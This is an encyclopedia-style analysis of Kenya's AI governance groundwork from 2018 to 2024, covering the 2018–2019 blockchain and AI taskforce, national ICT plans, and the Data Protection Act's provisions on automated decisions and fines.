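# Kenya's AI governance groundwork before its national strategy, 2018–2024

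## Kenya's digital policy institutions and economic plans

Kenya launched its first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI), the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, on 27 March 2025, after seven years of related work. In February 2018 the government appointed a taskforce on AI and distributed ledgers, or blockchains, which are shared records that many parties keep and whose past entries are very hard to alter. In 2019 the ministry for information and communications technology (ICT) published a Digital Economy Blueprint and a new national ICT policy. The country's first general data protection law, the Data Protection Act, came into force that November. The government published the ICT policy in the official gazette in August 2020, and a ten-year Digital Master Plan followed in 2022. A private-sector bill on robotics and AI in 2023 and a draft code of practice in 2024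 then shifted debate towards rules for AI itself.

None of this produced an AI law. The consultancy EY (2025), citing the strategy, reported that Kenya still relied on data protection law, sector-specific policies and proposed rules. Most of the groundwork therefore consists of reports and plans, and how much each document mattered depends partly on its type.

### Who makes digital policy, and what binds

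The ICT ministry, whose full name has changed over the years, drafts most of Kenya's digital policy. A Cabinet Secretary, the Kenyan equivalent of a minister, heads it. Joe Mucheru held the post when the Blueprint and the ICT policy came out, and William Kabogo held it when the AI strategy came out. The Communications Authority, a regulator, licenses and supervises telecommunications and broadcasting companies. Parliament makes statutes, and the courts can strike down a statute or halt a government programme that breaches the Constitution.

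These bodies work through instruments of very different weight.

| Instrument | Who produces it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce report | Experts whom the government appoints, often by a notice in the Kenya Gazette | None; the government may adopt the advice or leave it |
| Policy | A ministry | States the government's position; binds companies and citizens only where a statute gives it effect |
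| Strategy | A ministry | Sets goals and projects; creates no legal duties for the public |
| Bill | The government, a member of Parliament or a parliamentary committee | None until Parliament passes it and the president assents |
| Act | Parliament | Binds the state and everyone else, subject to the Constitution |

The line between a policy and a strategy is the hardest to see from outside. Kenya's 2025 AI strategy sets out a programme of projects and lists a national AI policy, which would state the government's position on AI, among the milestones still to come. According to Chepkorir (2026), in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*, the ministry began work on a policy covering AI and emerging technologies only in November 2025, with a target date of June 2026.

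### Kenya in 2018

Few countries had taken up mobile money as widely as Kenya. Transfers came to 3,638 billion Kenyan shillings in 2017, up 8.4 percent in a year, according to the Ministry of ICT's *Digital Economy Blueprint*, and by December 2018 there were 106.2 mobile subscriptions for every 100 inhabitants. Many Kenyans own several SIM cards, so the subscription figure overstates how many people had a phone. Network coverage was uneven. A 2016 study by the Communications Authority found 164 sub-locations (the smallest administrative units) with no mobile signal and 1,221 without 3G.

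The government had also just seen a public digital system fail in a presidential election. For the vote on 8 August 2017, the electoral commission relied on electronic equipment to identify voters and send results from polling stations to the national tallying centre. On 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the result. The judges found that the commission had not transmitted results as the law required, and the commission had failed to give the full access to its servers that the court had ordered. President Uhuru Kenyatta won the repeat election in October, which the opposition candidate, Raila Odinga, boycotted. A record that nobody could quietly alter would understandably appeal to a government in that position. The case also showed that the courts would ask how a state computer system had worked before accepting its results.

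The Big Four Agenda was the economic programme of Kenyatta's second term. The Blueprint lists its targets: manufacturing at 15 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), food and nutritional security for all, health coverage for the whole population, and at least 500,000 affordable homes over five years. None of these is a digital goal, so a ministry that wanted money or attention for digital work had to present it as a means to them and to Vision 2030, the country's long-term development plan. This probably explains some of the promotional tone of the documents that followed.

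The main constitutional provision on rights in this area was Article 31 of the 2010 Constitution, which gives every person a right to privacy. This includes the right not to have information about their family or private affairs "unnecessarily required or revealed", and it protects the privacy of communications. The article does not mention computers, but it applies to databases and automated systems that handle personal information as well as to paper files. In 2018 Kenya still had no general statute setting out what companies and ministries had to do to comply with it.

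### The Digital Economy Blueprint, 2019

The ministry wrote the Blueprint as a framework for Kenya and also as a model that other members of the Smart Africa Alliance, a group of African states, might adapt. It has five pillars:

- Digital Government: online public services and the platforms behind them.
- Digital Business: a market for digital trade, financial services and content.
- Infrastructure: affordable and reliable networks, along with power, logistics and devices.
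- Innovation-Driven Entrepreneurship: support for home-grown firms.
- Digital Skills and Values: a trained workforce with sound ethical practices.

The document gives two different lists of cross-cutting themes. The second chapter names four: legal and policy frameworks, emerging technologies, interoperability, and data. The eighth chapter, which should develop these, has six: an integrated ecosystem, data, emerging trends, green ICT, security, and the policy and regulatory framework. AI falls under "emerging trends", after gaming and the Internet of Things.

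Kenya's Ministry of ICT gave AI one short paragraph in the document. It defined AI as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and said that AI "already exists in some parts of the world". It added that in health, agriculture and retail, "machine intelligence has been known to effectively guide and make decisions". It mentioned no risks and recommended no action. The ministry was more careful in the next paragraph, on distributed ledgers, where it warned of criminal use, asked countries to build a legal framework to protect users, and advised Kenya to consider the Taskforce's recommendations. The Taskforce's remit also covered AI, but the ministry mentioned the Taskforce only in connection with blockchain.

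The Blueprint's recommendations on regulation apply to emerging technologies in general. It recommends that governments replace "regulate and forget" with rules that they keep adjusting, judge results instead of form, and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Rules should also vary with the level of risk and be aligned across countries. These are sensible recommendations, and weighting rules by risk later became common in AI regulation elsewhere. But the same chapter also urges regulators to promote "permissionless innovation", which means letting companies launch products without first asking a regulator. The two ideas are compatible for a payment app of modest reach, but they can conflict for a high-risk system, since weighting by risk may well require a check before launch. The ministry did not say which should take priority.

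The Blueprint has a similar tension over data. It calls data security and "informational autonomy", a person's control over their own data, cornerstones of democracy, and it refers to a data protection bill then under discussion. But it also declares that "avoiding data collection and storage can no longer be our guiding principle", whereas data protection laws commonly require organisations to collect no more data than they need.

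The list of contributors may help explain the emphasis. Besides government bodies, the ministry thanked Dell, Intel, Cisco, Oracle, Huawei, Safaricom and Telkom Kenya, along with industry associations, a start-up incubator and the network that connects universities. It named no human rights or consumer organisation, although it also described wider national consultations.

The Blueprint mentions AI in a few other places, nearly always as an opportunity. It lists AI first among the "disruptive technologies" that could help Kenya leapfrog stages of development, and includes it among the advanced skills that universities should teach. The closest it comes to a measurable AI target is a proposal to count ICT graduates with proven competence in advanced skills, including AI and machine learning. An annex describes a more concrete plan for Konza Technopolis, the planned smart city south-east of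 Nairobi, whose data centre was to improve public safety through automated surveillance, sensors and "facial recognition capabilities". The ministry did not label this as AI, but facial recognition is a use of AI with obvious consequences under Article 31, and the annex presents it only as a benefit to residents and businesses.

The Blueprint promotes AI but addresses its regulation only in general terms. It assigns no AI duties to any official, sets aside no money for AI and sets no dates. It also only proposes the Digital Economy Implementation Secretariat, a body drawn from government, business, universities and social organisations that was to oversee the whole programme.

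### The National ICT Policy, 2019 and 2020

Sources date Kenya's national ICT policy to either 2019 or 2020 because it was issued twice. The Ministry of ICT's *National Information, Communications and Technology (ICT) Policy* (2019) is dated November 2019, and *Kenya ICT policy 2019 Highlights*, a summary on the Kenyan site Vellum, gives its publication date as 30 December 2019. On 7 August 2020 the Cabinet Secretary reissued the policy in the Kenya Gazette as a legal instrument, *The National Information Communications and Technology (ICT) Policy Guidelines, 2020*. Abuya (2020) uses the earlier date for the gazetted policy in the headline *The National ICT Policy 2019 Goes Live in the Kenya Gazette*.

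The second date matters more because the Gazette notice relies on section 5C of the Kenya Information and Communications Act, the statute that governs the sector. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert recorded in *Adoption of ICT policy including local ownership requirement for licensing* that the guidelines raised the local ownership companies need for a licence to provide ICT services from 20 to 30 percent. The law firm Anjarwalla & Khanna alerted its clients to the change in *ICT Companies To Have 30 Percent Local Shareholding Under New Policy* (2020). A Kenyan policy can therefore bind companies, including those with foreign investors, when the ministry ties it to a statute and to something they need, such as a licence.

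The policy mostly commits the state to funding and encouraging emerging technology. One of its objectives is to create infrastructure and frameworks that support the growth of data centres, the Internet of Things and machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn patterns from data. Every two years the government is to reassess its research priorities and "set five new technology goals". It is then to fund investment in the chosen technologies, encourage companies to invest too, and pay for scholarships, grants and innovation awards. The 2019 version's table of contents lists "Emerging Technologies" and a "Council for the Future" in the chapter on skills and innovation, while the policy has a separate part called "Rules". The overview of the rules does include blockchain, alongside identity management and cryptography.

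The policy went further than the Blueprint in one respect, by giving the government a task to repeat every two years. But the government could choose which technologies the task covered, and the policy's overview does not single out AI. A ministry could therefore have completed the task with five goals on other technologies, such as satellites and batteries.

Two other commitments in the policy were relevant to AI, though neither mentioned it. The policy required that "Kenyan data remains in Kenya", stored in a way that protects citizens' privacy, which would affect any AI service that processes data on servers abroad. It also directed public bodies to prefer Kenyan-built systems when they buy technology. Data sovereignty appears again in the opening summary of the 2025 strategy.

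The policy's account of internet access in Kenya deserves some caution. Its Kenya Gazette text credits state investment with giving 99.9 percent of citizens internet access, mostly by mobile phone, but the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* puts internet penetration at 40.8 percent in March 2024, or 22.71 million users. The higher figure can only describe people within range of a signal. The gap is large enough to change what a plan for online public services or AI could realistically achieve.

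By May 2021, the ICT policy had been in the Gazette for nine months and the Data Protection Act had been in force for eighteen months. That month, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's *Old Cracks, New Tech* (2021) still recommended a comprehensive review of AI already in use by public bodies and private companies in Kenya to find gaps in law and policy. It also called a framework for applying the Act to AI and blockchain "urgently required".

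### The Digital Master Plan, 2022–2032

The Kenya National Digital Master Plan set out a ten-year programme of projects rather than principles. It has four pillars: digital infrastructure; digital government services and data management; digital skills; and digital innovation, enterprise and business. The Standard's *Kenya Kwanza digital master plan key to job creation, economic growth* counts the alignment of policy, law and regulation as a fifth. The plan's best-known target, 100,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, falls under digital infrastructure.

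Kenyatta's government published the plan a few months before the August 2022 election brought William Ruto to the presidency. The Standard reported that Ruto's administration continued the projects and made the plan the basis of its own digital programme.

The Master Plan's most important passage on AI calls for a national AI strategy. EY describes the plan as outlining AI's transformative potential, which is promotional language close to the Blueprint's. But the plan went further than the Blueprint, which had only listed AI among other trends, by calling for a government document devoted to AI, a task whose completion anyone could check. The ministry completed the strategy in March 2025, about three years into the ten-year plan, with an implementation budget that Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, put at 152 billion shillings.

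## The 2018–2019 taskforce on blockchain and AI

Kenya's first official body on AI, the Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce, started work four years before the Digital Master Plan called for a national AI strategy. Joe Mucheru named its members on 28 February 2018. He had confirmed in January that he would set up a blockchain taskforce, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce*, and people had been asking the ministry to include them. The plan therefore predated President Kenyatta's remarks on the need to keep up with digital technology, which Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce* noted came a day before the announcement.

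### Mandate and members

Mucheru created the Taskforce through Gazette Notice No. 2095, which Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* entry dates to 28 February and which appeared in the Gazette of 9 March. Baraka FM (2018) quoted its terms, which called for the "exploration and analysis" of digital technologies that could transform the economy, such as distributed ledgers, AI, 5G wireless networks and the Internet of Things. The Taskforce was to examine how such technologies could help deliver the Big Four Agenda and to submit a progress report after three months.

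Mucheru described a larger task to the press. CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence* reported that he wanted a roadmap for the next fifteen years, split into five-year periods because technology changes so fast. Recommendations for the first period, ending in about 2022, were due within three months, with later milestones in 2027 and 2032. The notice required only a progress report at three months, but Mucheru seems to have expected recommendations by then.

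Published figures for the size of the Taskforce range from ten to fourteen. The Kenyan website Abacus counted ten members, leaving out the chair, and CIO Africa counted the same group as eleven by including the chair. The ministry's account of the handover, by Korir (2019), names thirteen members besides the chair, adding Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi. Mucheru therefore announced eleven people, and the Taskforce had fourteen when it finished.

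The chair was Bitange Ndemo, a business professor at the University of Nairobi who had earlier been the ICT ministry's most senior civil servant. CIO Africa gave the jobs of most of the others:

- Stephen Chege was director of corporate affairs at Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, and handled its relations with regulators.
- Charity Wayua and Elizabeth Ondula worked at IBM Research Africa.
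- Fred Michuki ran Mobile Financial Solutions.
- Lesley Mbogo, who appears in the ministry's later list as Lesley Chege, worked at the solar company M-KOPA.
- Juliana Rotich, a co-founder of the crowdsourcing platform Ushahidi, was a partner at an investment firm.
- John Walubengo was dean of computing at Multimedia University.
- Michael Onyango had been ICT minister in the Kisumu county government.

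South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* adds Cisco and the African Development Bank to the list of employers. Ndemo also had a link to Safaricom, which the Internet Society's *Bitange Ndemo* profile lists among the organisations he served as an adviser or board member.

The group was well qualified but commercial. Safaricom runs M-Pesa, the country's main mobile money service, so it had a direct interest in anything the Taskforce recommended on payments. None of the employers above was a consumer or human rights organisation. Techweez (2019) reported that Mucheru described the results as "recommendations that have come from the industry".

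### The delay

The Taskforce started collecting evidence quickly. Kenya's Ministry of ICT scheduled presentations by innovators, experts and institutions for 17 to 19 April 2018 at Teleposta Towers in Nairobi. The report was ready by 21 November, according to *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (Kondo, 2018). Onyango told an audience at a university near Nairobi that it was 192 pages long and focused on areas that could help the Big Four Agenda. Mucheru received it eight months later.

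Members of the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet) mailing list, where officials, companies and activists discuss technology policy, were waiting for the taskforce's report. In January 2019 Otieno (2019), in *Relation between blockchain and real world*, shared a sceptical article on the uses of blockchain for them to read in the meantime. On 1 April Hussein (2019), in *Blockchain Taskforce Report*, asked Ndemo for an update and put the delay at almost nine months. Slow publication was evidently a general problem at the time. Another member, Mwendwa Kivuva, replied to Hussein with a list of six documents on which members were awaiting government action, including the data protection bill and, the oldest, a draft ICT policy from 2016.

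Barrack Otieno then told the thread that the ministry had met the Kenya Private Sector Alliance (KEPSA), a business lobby, earlier that week, and that he thought "some updates were given". Others asked why nobody else had been invited. Otieno suggested that KEPSA had represented all stakeholders, and Hussein answered that nobody should confuse KEPSA with the Kenyan people. The exchange is weak evidence that KEPSA had privileged access to the report, since Otieno was unsure what the meeting had covered, but it does show that some people outside business felt excluded before they had read any of the report.

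Ndemo handed the report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*, to Mucheru on 25 July 2019, almost seventeen months after the appointment. It had 123 pages, 69 fewer than Onyango had announced. The difference may reflect cuts or only a new layout. Mucheru said that Kenyans would be able to comment on the report before it went to Parliament, and that the government would fully support the recommendations. In the remarks that Techweez reported, he also made the weaker promise that the government would examine them.

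Under the notice, the Taskforce was to analyse several technologies. The roadmap covered blockchain as well as AI, and the report came out in 2019. Some later writing on African AI policy wrongly says that the Taskforce was set up to write a national AI strategy and reported in 2022. The confusion may come from the Digital Master Plan of 2022.

### Corruption and the case for blockchain

*Old Cracks, New Tech*, by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola for the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, gives the fullest account of the report. Nyabola found that the Taskforce treated corruption as the main obstacle to nation-building and technology as a way round it. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption* (2019) quoted Mucheru making the same point in similar words.

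Walubengo explained the reasoning in the Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*. One ICT director normally controls a ministry's database and can alter it or let others do so, and sometimes a junior technician can make changes too. On a blockchain, several independent systems check each entry against rules fixed in advance before accepting it, and nobody can easily change it afterwards. A corrupt official would have to subvert many systems instead of one. Walubengo said this would help registries for land, medicine distribution and insurance claims.

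The argument is sound, but it covers only what happens to an entry after someone has made it. If a clerk takes a bribe and registers the wrong owner of a plot, a blockchain will preserve the false entry. The technology can do little about this kind of fraud, so it depends on honest registration.

The Taskforce's precedents were also weaker than they looked, because some were plans rather than results. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya’s Blockchain adoption* reported that the Taskforce cited Spain, Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine as countries that had used blockchain and AI against corruption with tremendous success. Business Today's *How blockchain technology can help reduce fraud in Kenya*, drawing on the same report, described Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine as "looking to reform" their land registries.

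The Taskforce made twelve recommendations, each with several proposals under it. The main ones, as Business Daily, South Africa Today and Korir describe them, were these:

| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Land | Automate all land records, revise the land laws to allow electronic titles, and use blockchain to make transactions visible |
| Elections | Tally votes on a blockchain, first for county assembly seats and eventually for the presidency |
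| Public debt | Raise money through initial coin offerings |
| Payments | Build a national gateway connecting banks, cash machines and mobile money; issue a state digital currency |
| Public services | Keep one authoritative record of government documents, tied to the new Huduma Namba identity scheme, and give each citizen a "digital locker" |
| Farming | Pay subsidies in a blockchain "Agri-token"; trace food from seed to market |
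| Health | Trace medicines, manage patients' consent, and reward patients who share data for research |

The election proposal was the most cautious of these, with good reason, since the 2017 vote had been annulled. The Taskforce cited Sierra Leone, where it said a blockchain tally had run alongside the normal count in 2018. A parallel tally is a fair test of whether the software can record votes, but the official result did not depend on it. Mucheru was less patient than his advisers. In the Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war*, he welcomed the likelihood of an electronic election in 2022, with the outcome known by midnight, but Kenyans voted on paper that year.

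The Taskforce's riskiest idea was the initial coin offering, in which an issuer raises money by selling newly created digital tokens. The Taskforce wanted a legal framework that would let citizens fund businesses this way, and it wanted the state to try it too. *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens* (Ogundeji, 2019) quoted its suggestion of "an infrastructure coin or one that deals with the problem of unemployment". Business Today cited Venezuela's oil-backed cryptocurrency as a precedent but admitted that it was a desperate move. It is hard to see how a coin would have cut Kenya's debt. If the state promised to buy the tokens back, it would still be borrowing, and if it did not, the buyers would carry the risk. The Central Bank and the Capital Markets Authority, the securities regulator, had both warned the public about cryptocurrencies around the time the Taskforce was appointed.

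Accounts of the digital currency differ. Walubengo described tokens that the Central Bank would exchange with retail banks, essentially an upgrade to its record-keeping that would change little for ordinary Kenyans. The cryptocurrency news site BitcoinKE described a sovereign currency that people could trade worldwide, which would be a major monetary reform.

### What the Taskforce wrote about AI

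According to Nyabola, the Taskforce saw three benefits in AI: data analytics, more efficient decisions and prediction. It applied these to the Big Four. AI could shorten triage in hospitals and bring specialists closer to patients, forecast droughts and pest attacks, predict when factory machines would fail, and help people search for housing and value property. These uses were plausible, but most were things AI "might" do in Kenya, with few Kenyan results to support them.

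The Taskforce's practical examples were two Kenyan start-ups, Twiga Foods and M-Shule. Twiga connects farmers with small retailers, and the Taskforce described it as using AI with blockchain to track goods and to build credit records for customers who could not otherwise borrow. M-Shule teaches pupils through mobile phones, continually assessing each one and adjusting the lessons. Nyabola looked into both companies and found that Twiga's use of AI was at an early stage, with little public information about it. M-Shule had run a pilot in 15 schools in 2018, but pandemic school closures and a curriculum review then slowed its progress. Because both companies were private, their experience gave little evidence of whether a ministry could use AI well.

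The Taskforce was more forthcoming about risks than the ministry had been in the Digital Economy Blueprint, which mentioned none for AI. It named four:

- mass unemployment as machines take over tasks, particularly in the civil service;
- violations of privacy as the state becomes able to collect more data and watch more people;
- biased or otherwise unethical systems, including those trained on bad data;
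- weapons, both in cyberattacks and in physical form such as drones.

The taskforce also warned of bias in AI systems used in Kenya. Local training data were scarce, so many available systems had been trained on data from countries unlike Kenya and could produce dangerous results when used in Kenya. To address this, the taskforce proposed more local research.

Walubengo had made a similar point in 2018 in the Nation article *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, warning that faulty datasets could lead to "potentially fatal outcomes" in medicine. He proposed storing critical data on a blockchain. That would stop anyone from tampering with the data, but most bias comes from what the data leave out or record wrongly, and a blockchain would preserve those errors.

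### Sandboxes, experts and existing law

South Africa Today described the report as calling for the state to regulate AI and blockchain, while Nyabola described it as calling for a "permissive regulatory environment". Both descriptions are fair, because the Taskforce wanted regulation that would protect citizens and leave companies room to experiment. Its main tool for this was the regulatory sandbox.

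Firms usually apply to join a sandbox. The regulator admits a firm for a limited period, caps the number of customers or the money at stake, relaxes certain rules and monitors the results. At the end it can license the product, change its rules or stop the test. This lets the regulator learn about a product before writing permanent rules for it. However, customers in the test have less protection than everyone else, so their safety depends heavily on the limits and on who enforces them.

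The Taskforce recommended a sandbox for financial technology, but Nyabola's account suggests a broader measure, suspending existing laws that might prohibit some AI activities. A ministry could not do that alone, because regulators can waive their own rules but changing a statute takes an act of Parliament. The constitutional right to privacy would also still apply inside a sandbox. A sandbox suits a payment app much better than a police facial recognition system, because the people affected by the police system have not agreed to take part.

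The second proposal was a national "brains trust", a standing group of experts that would follow AI developments abroad and help the ministry prepare for them. This was sensible, since the report would date quickly. The third was for the government to bring an existing law, the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, fully into operation, with a national coordination committee and regular enforcement. That would help against hacking and fraud but do little for someone refused a loan by a badly trained AI system. Neither Nyabola nor Business Daily describes any proposal for a separate AI law or an AI regulator.

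### Nyabola's critique

Nyabola made three criticisms of the report. The first was that it gave AI less attention than blockchain, which suggested to her that the government saw blockchain as far more useful. The imbalance is hard to dispute. BitcoinKE's one-line summaries of the twelve recommendations don't mention AI. A cryptocurrency site might well favour blockchain in its summary, but AI also has a secondary role in Business Daily's longer account, mostly in detecting fraud and checking what banks report.

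Nyabola's second criticism was that the Taskforce did not factor major concerns about privacy and autonomy into its plans for deploying AI. She has a good case. The plans relied on the government collecting large amounts of data about citizens, and the Taskforce named profitability as a desirable outcome. It also recommended linking public services to a national identity database, although it had identified surveillance as a risk and Kenya did not yet have a data protection law. Her criticism would be too strong if applied to the whole report, since her own summary lists state surveillance among the dangers the Taskforce named, and Business Daily mentions the proposal to manage patients' consent.

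The AI report was thin on privacy, perhaps because the ministry had a separate taskforce developing a policy and legal framework for privacy and data protection. Mucheru extended that taskforce's term in a March notice in the Kenya Gazette (2019). But both groups answered to the same Cabinet Secretary, who could have asked them to coordinate. The AI plans could at least have been made conditional on the new law.

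Nyabola wrote in May 2021 that the government had begun to carry out only one of the Taskforce's recommendations, the single identity database. This gives the report too much credit, because the Taskforce endorsed a project that was already under way. By her dating, the government announced registration for Huduma Namba in February 2019, five months before the Taskforce handed over its report, and the scheme followed decades of attempts to reform identity records.

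More broadly, Nyabola argued that AI could improve logistics or farming without much threat to anyone's rights, but that policing, surveillance and similar uses need room for human intervention. The Taskforce's examples came largely from the first kind of use, while many of its recommendations concerned the state's dealings with citizens. She also objected that some of the medical technologies the Taskforce praised came from university groups that later set up companies, after Kenyans had provided the data for free.

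Walubengo was more hopeful, but his evidence supports the same conclusion. A year after the launch, in the Nation's *Is Kenya's blockchain and AI dream dead?*, he "reluctantly" gave progress a score of 50 percent. Banks, insurers, retailers and telecoms companies were using AI to predict what customers would buy and to detect fraud. The score mainly reflected this use by companies, which had commercial reasons to adopt AI without a government report. He had seen no similar use in the public sector, and blockchain records for land or certificates had made very little progress. He blamed a shortage of skills and doubted the will to fight corruption, since the people who would have to approve a tamper-proof system might be profiting from the existing one. This is a serious problem for the Taskforce's central idea.

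### What happened to the recommendations

Few people seem to have read the report. In June 2021 Ndemo asked KICTANet's members to comment on the OECD's draft framework for classifying AI systems. James Mbugua asked in reply what the Kenyan taskforce had found, and why Ndemo was not seeking views on that instead. Ndemo sent a link to the report, and Chigogo (2021) thanked him. BitcoinKE had published the same link at the launch two years earlier. Mbugua's question suggests that the public consultation Mucheru had promised did not reach even people who followed ICT policy closely.

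At least two Kenyan regulators have set up sandboxes. The Capital Markets Authority ran one for financial products and reviewed it in its *CMA Kenya Regulatory Sandbox Impact Report* (2024). That sandbox cannot have resulted from the Taskforce's report, because BitcoinKE lists it among the initiatives that the Taskforce highlighted in 2019. The Communications Authority also has a sandbox, which the OECD's database of AI policies dates to 2025 in its entry *Regulatory Sandbox*. By then, six years after the report, sandboxes were common in many countries, so the Taskforce probably had little influence on it.

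Regulation of digital assets followed a similar path. In February 2024 the Blockchain Association of Kenya drafted a bill to regulate digital asset companies, Techpoint Africa reported. There is some continuity with the Taskforce, since BitcoinKE says the association was one of the groups it highlighted, but the association drafted the bill after Parliament asked the community for one, at a time when the industry was also fighting a 3 percent tax on digital asset trading. In January 2025, more than five years after the Taskforce recommended a framework for coin offerings, the IMF's *Kenya* (2025), a technical report that the Capital Markets Authority had requested, was still setting out objectives for crypto regulation.

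The Taskforce's clearest legacy was its members' expertise. In 2023 a later Cabinet Secretary, Eliud Owalo, appointed two of them, Walubengo and Obam, to a team he set up to review media and communications laws, according to the Nation's *CS Eliud Owalo sets up team to review key media and communications*. The team had only six months, so it could not serve as the standing group on AI that the Taskforce had wanted.

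## The Data Protection Act and its regulator

The Data Protection Act does not mention AI, but it was the closest thing Kenya had to an AI law before 2025. It governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data, and most AI systems that make decisions about people depend on such data.

### How the Act came to pass

A member of the ICT ministry's data protection taskforce recalled in the Nation's *Data protection Act* that a bill had sat in Parliament for over ten years with little progress. Techweez (2018) noted that a draft from 2012 or 2013 had lapsed. Work restarted in May 2018 in both the ministry and the Senate. The ministry's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Privacy and Data Protection Policy* (2018) dates the taskforce to a Gazette notice of 11 May, and the Senate published a rival text, *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018* (2019), on 30 May.

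The Huduma Namba scheme then made data protection urgent. Late in 2018 Parliament amended the law on registering persons to create a single database of personal information on all Kenyans and foreign residents. The amendment, part of an omnibus bill that changed dozens of other statutes, also allowed the state to collect DNA and GPS coordinates. Three organisations sued, including the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members go through extra security vetting to get identity documents.

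| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 January 2019 | The identity amendment takes effect |
| 1 April 2019 | The High Court issues interim orders |
| 10 July 2019 | The Senate passes its own data protection bill |
| September 2019 | The High Court hears the case |
| 8 November 2019 | The president signs the Data Protection Act |
| 25 November 2019 | The Act takes effect |
| 30 January 2020 | The High Court gives judgment |

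The dates don't support the claim in some accounts that the courts forced the law through. Both 2018 drafting efforts began before Parliament voted on the identity amendment. In April 2019 the judges let registration continue as long as it was voluntary and officials took no DNA or GPS data, The Standard reported. Their final judgment came two months after the Act took effect.

Public anger over the registration drive probably sped up the law's passage. The Ministry of Sports, Culture and Heritage's *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act* attributes the faster passage to concerns about the drive. In July 2019, Techweez (2019) had suggested more tentatively that President Kenyatta's reported approval of a draft was a response to the same concerns.

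The court did force the government to write further rules. According to *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY* (Mutung'u and Satar, 2020), the judges struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates and allowed the rest of the scheme to proceed only if the state first enacted an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". The government issued data protection regulations for civil registration later in 2020. Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* complained that officials were continuing with the scheme regardless, and reported that the Nubian Rights Forum had appealed.

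### Scope and impact assessments

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) applies to anyone established in Kenya who processes personal data there. Under section 4, it also applies to those based elsewhere who process the data of people in Kenya. A Californian company that scores borrowers in Kenya is therefore covered even if it has no office there. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, combining and using data, so the Act can apply both when a developer trains a model on personal data and when a customer uses the model.

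Section 31 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The data controller, which decides why and how to use the data, must describe the planned processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. If the assessment still shows a high risk, the controller must consult the Data Commissioner, who heads the regulator. Assessment reports are due sixty days before processing starts.

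Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), which carry a 2021 number but took effect on 14 January 2022, list what counts as high risk, including automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, biometric data, large-scale processing and "innovative use" of new technology. Most AI systems that handle personal data would meet at least one of these criteria.

The regulations also weaken the check by letting the controller begin processing, with its report counted as approved, if the Commissioner does not respond within sixty days. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but it means an overloaded office could approve a dangerous system without reading the report.

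### Section 35 and automated decisions

Section 35 is the Act's most direct rule on AI. It gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has consented.

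When a controller does make such a decision, the procedure is as follows:

1. The controller tells the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that a machine alone made the decision.
2. The person may ask the controller either to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not solely automated.
3. The controller considers the request, along with any relevant information the person supplies, and complies with it.
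4. The controller reports in writing what it did and what the outcome was.

The exceptions apply to the right, but the duty to notify is in a separate subsection that has no exceptions. On a plain reading, a company that can rely on a contract or on consent must still send the notice and answer the request. The section requires only "reasonable" periods for these steps and sets no deadline in days.

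Regulation 22 requires an explanation, which section 35 does not. Controllers must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. They must also prevent errors, eliminate discriminatory effects, and let people obtain human intervention and express their point of view. Probably no credit model could meet a standard of eliminating bias entirely. These regulations do not apply to civil registration bodies, which have their own.

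Suppose a lending app refuses a woman in Kisumu a loan of 10,000 shillings, and no employee sees her application. The lender would probably argue that the automated decision was necessary for a contract. It has to assess her before lending, but it is less clear that the assessment has to be fully automated, since a loan officer could do it. The lender could rely on consent instead, but the regulations do not treat consent as free when it is a non-negotiable part of the terms.

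Either way, the lender owes her a written notice. She should ask for a new decision with a human involved, because a lender asked only to "reconsider" might run the same model again. She should also ask how the model works and send anything it may have missed, such as proof of a second income. An employee then reviews the case, and the lender writes back with the result. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the Commissioner, who has ninety days to investigate and conclude the complaint.

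A loan applicant may still be refused after a review, since the Act gives her a right to have the decision reconsidered but no right to credit. If the first notice on her phone reads only "loan declined", she may never learn that she could contest the decision.

### The maximum fine

Under section 63, the Commissioner can fine an offender up to five million shillings or, for a business, up to 1 percent of its turnover in the previous financial year, "whichever is lower". A large business therefore cannot be fined more than five million shillings, whatever its turnover. The European Union's data protection law, which Kenya's resembles in many respects, uses the higher of its two figures for companies.

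A small lender with a turnover of 20 million shillings can be fined at most 1 percent of that, or 200,000 shillings. For a telecoms company with a turnover of 100 billion, 1 percent would be one billion, so the lower limit of five million applies, which is 0.005 percent of turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million shillings. Above that level, the maximum fine shrinks as a share of turnover as the business grows, so it does little to deter the companies that hold the most data.

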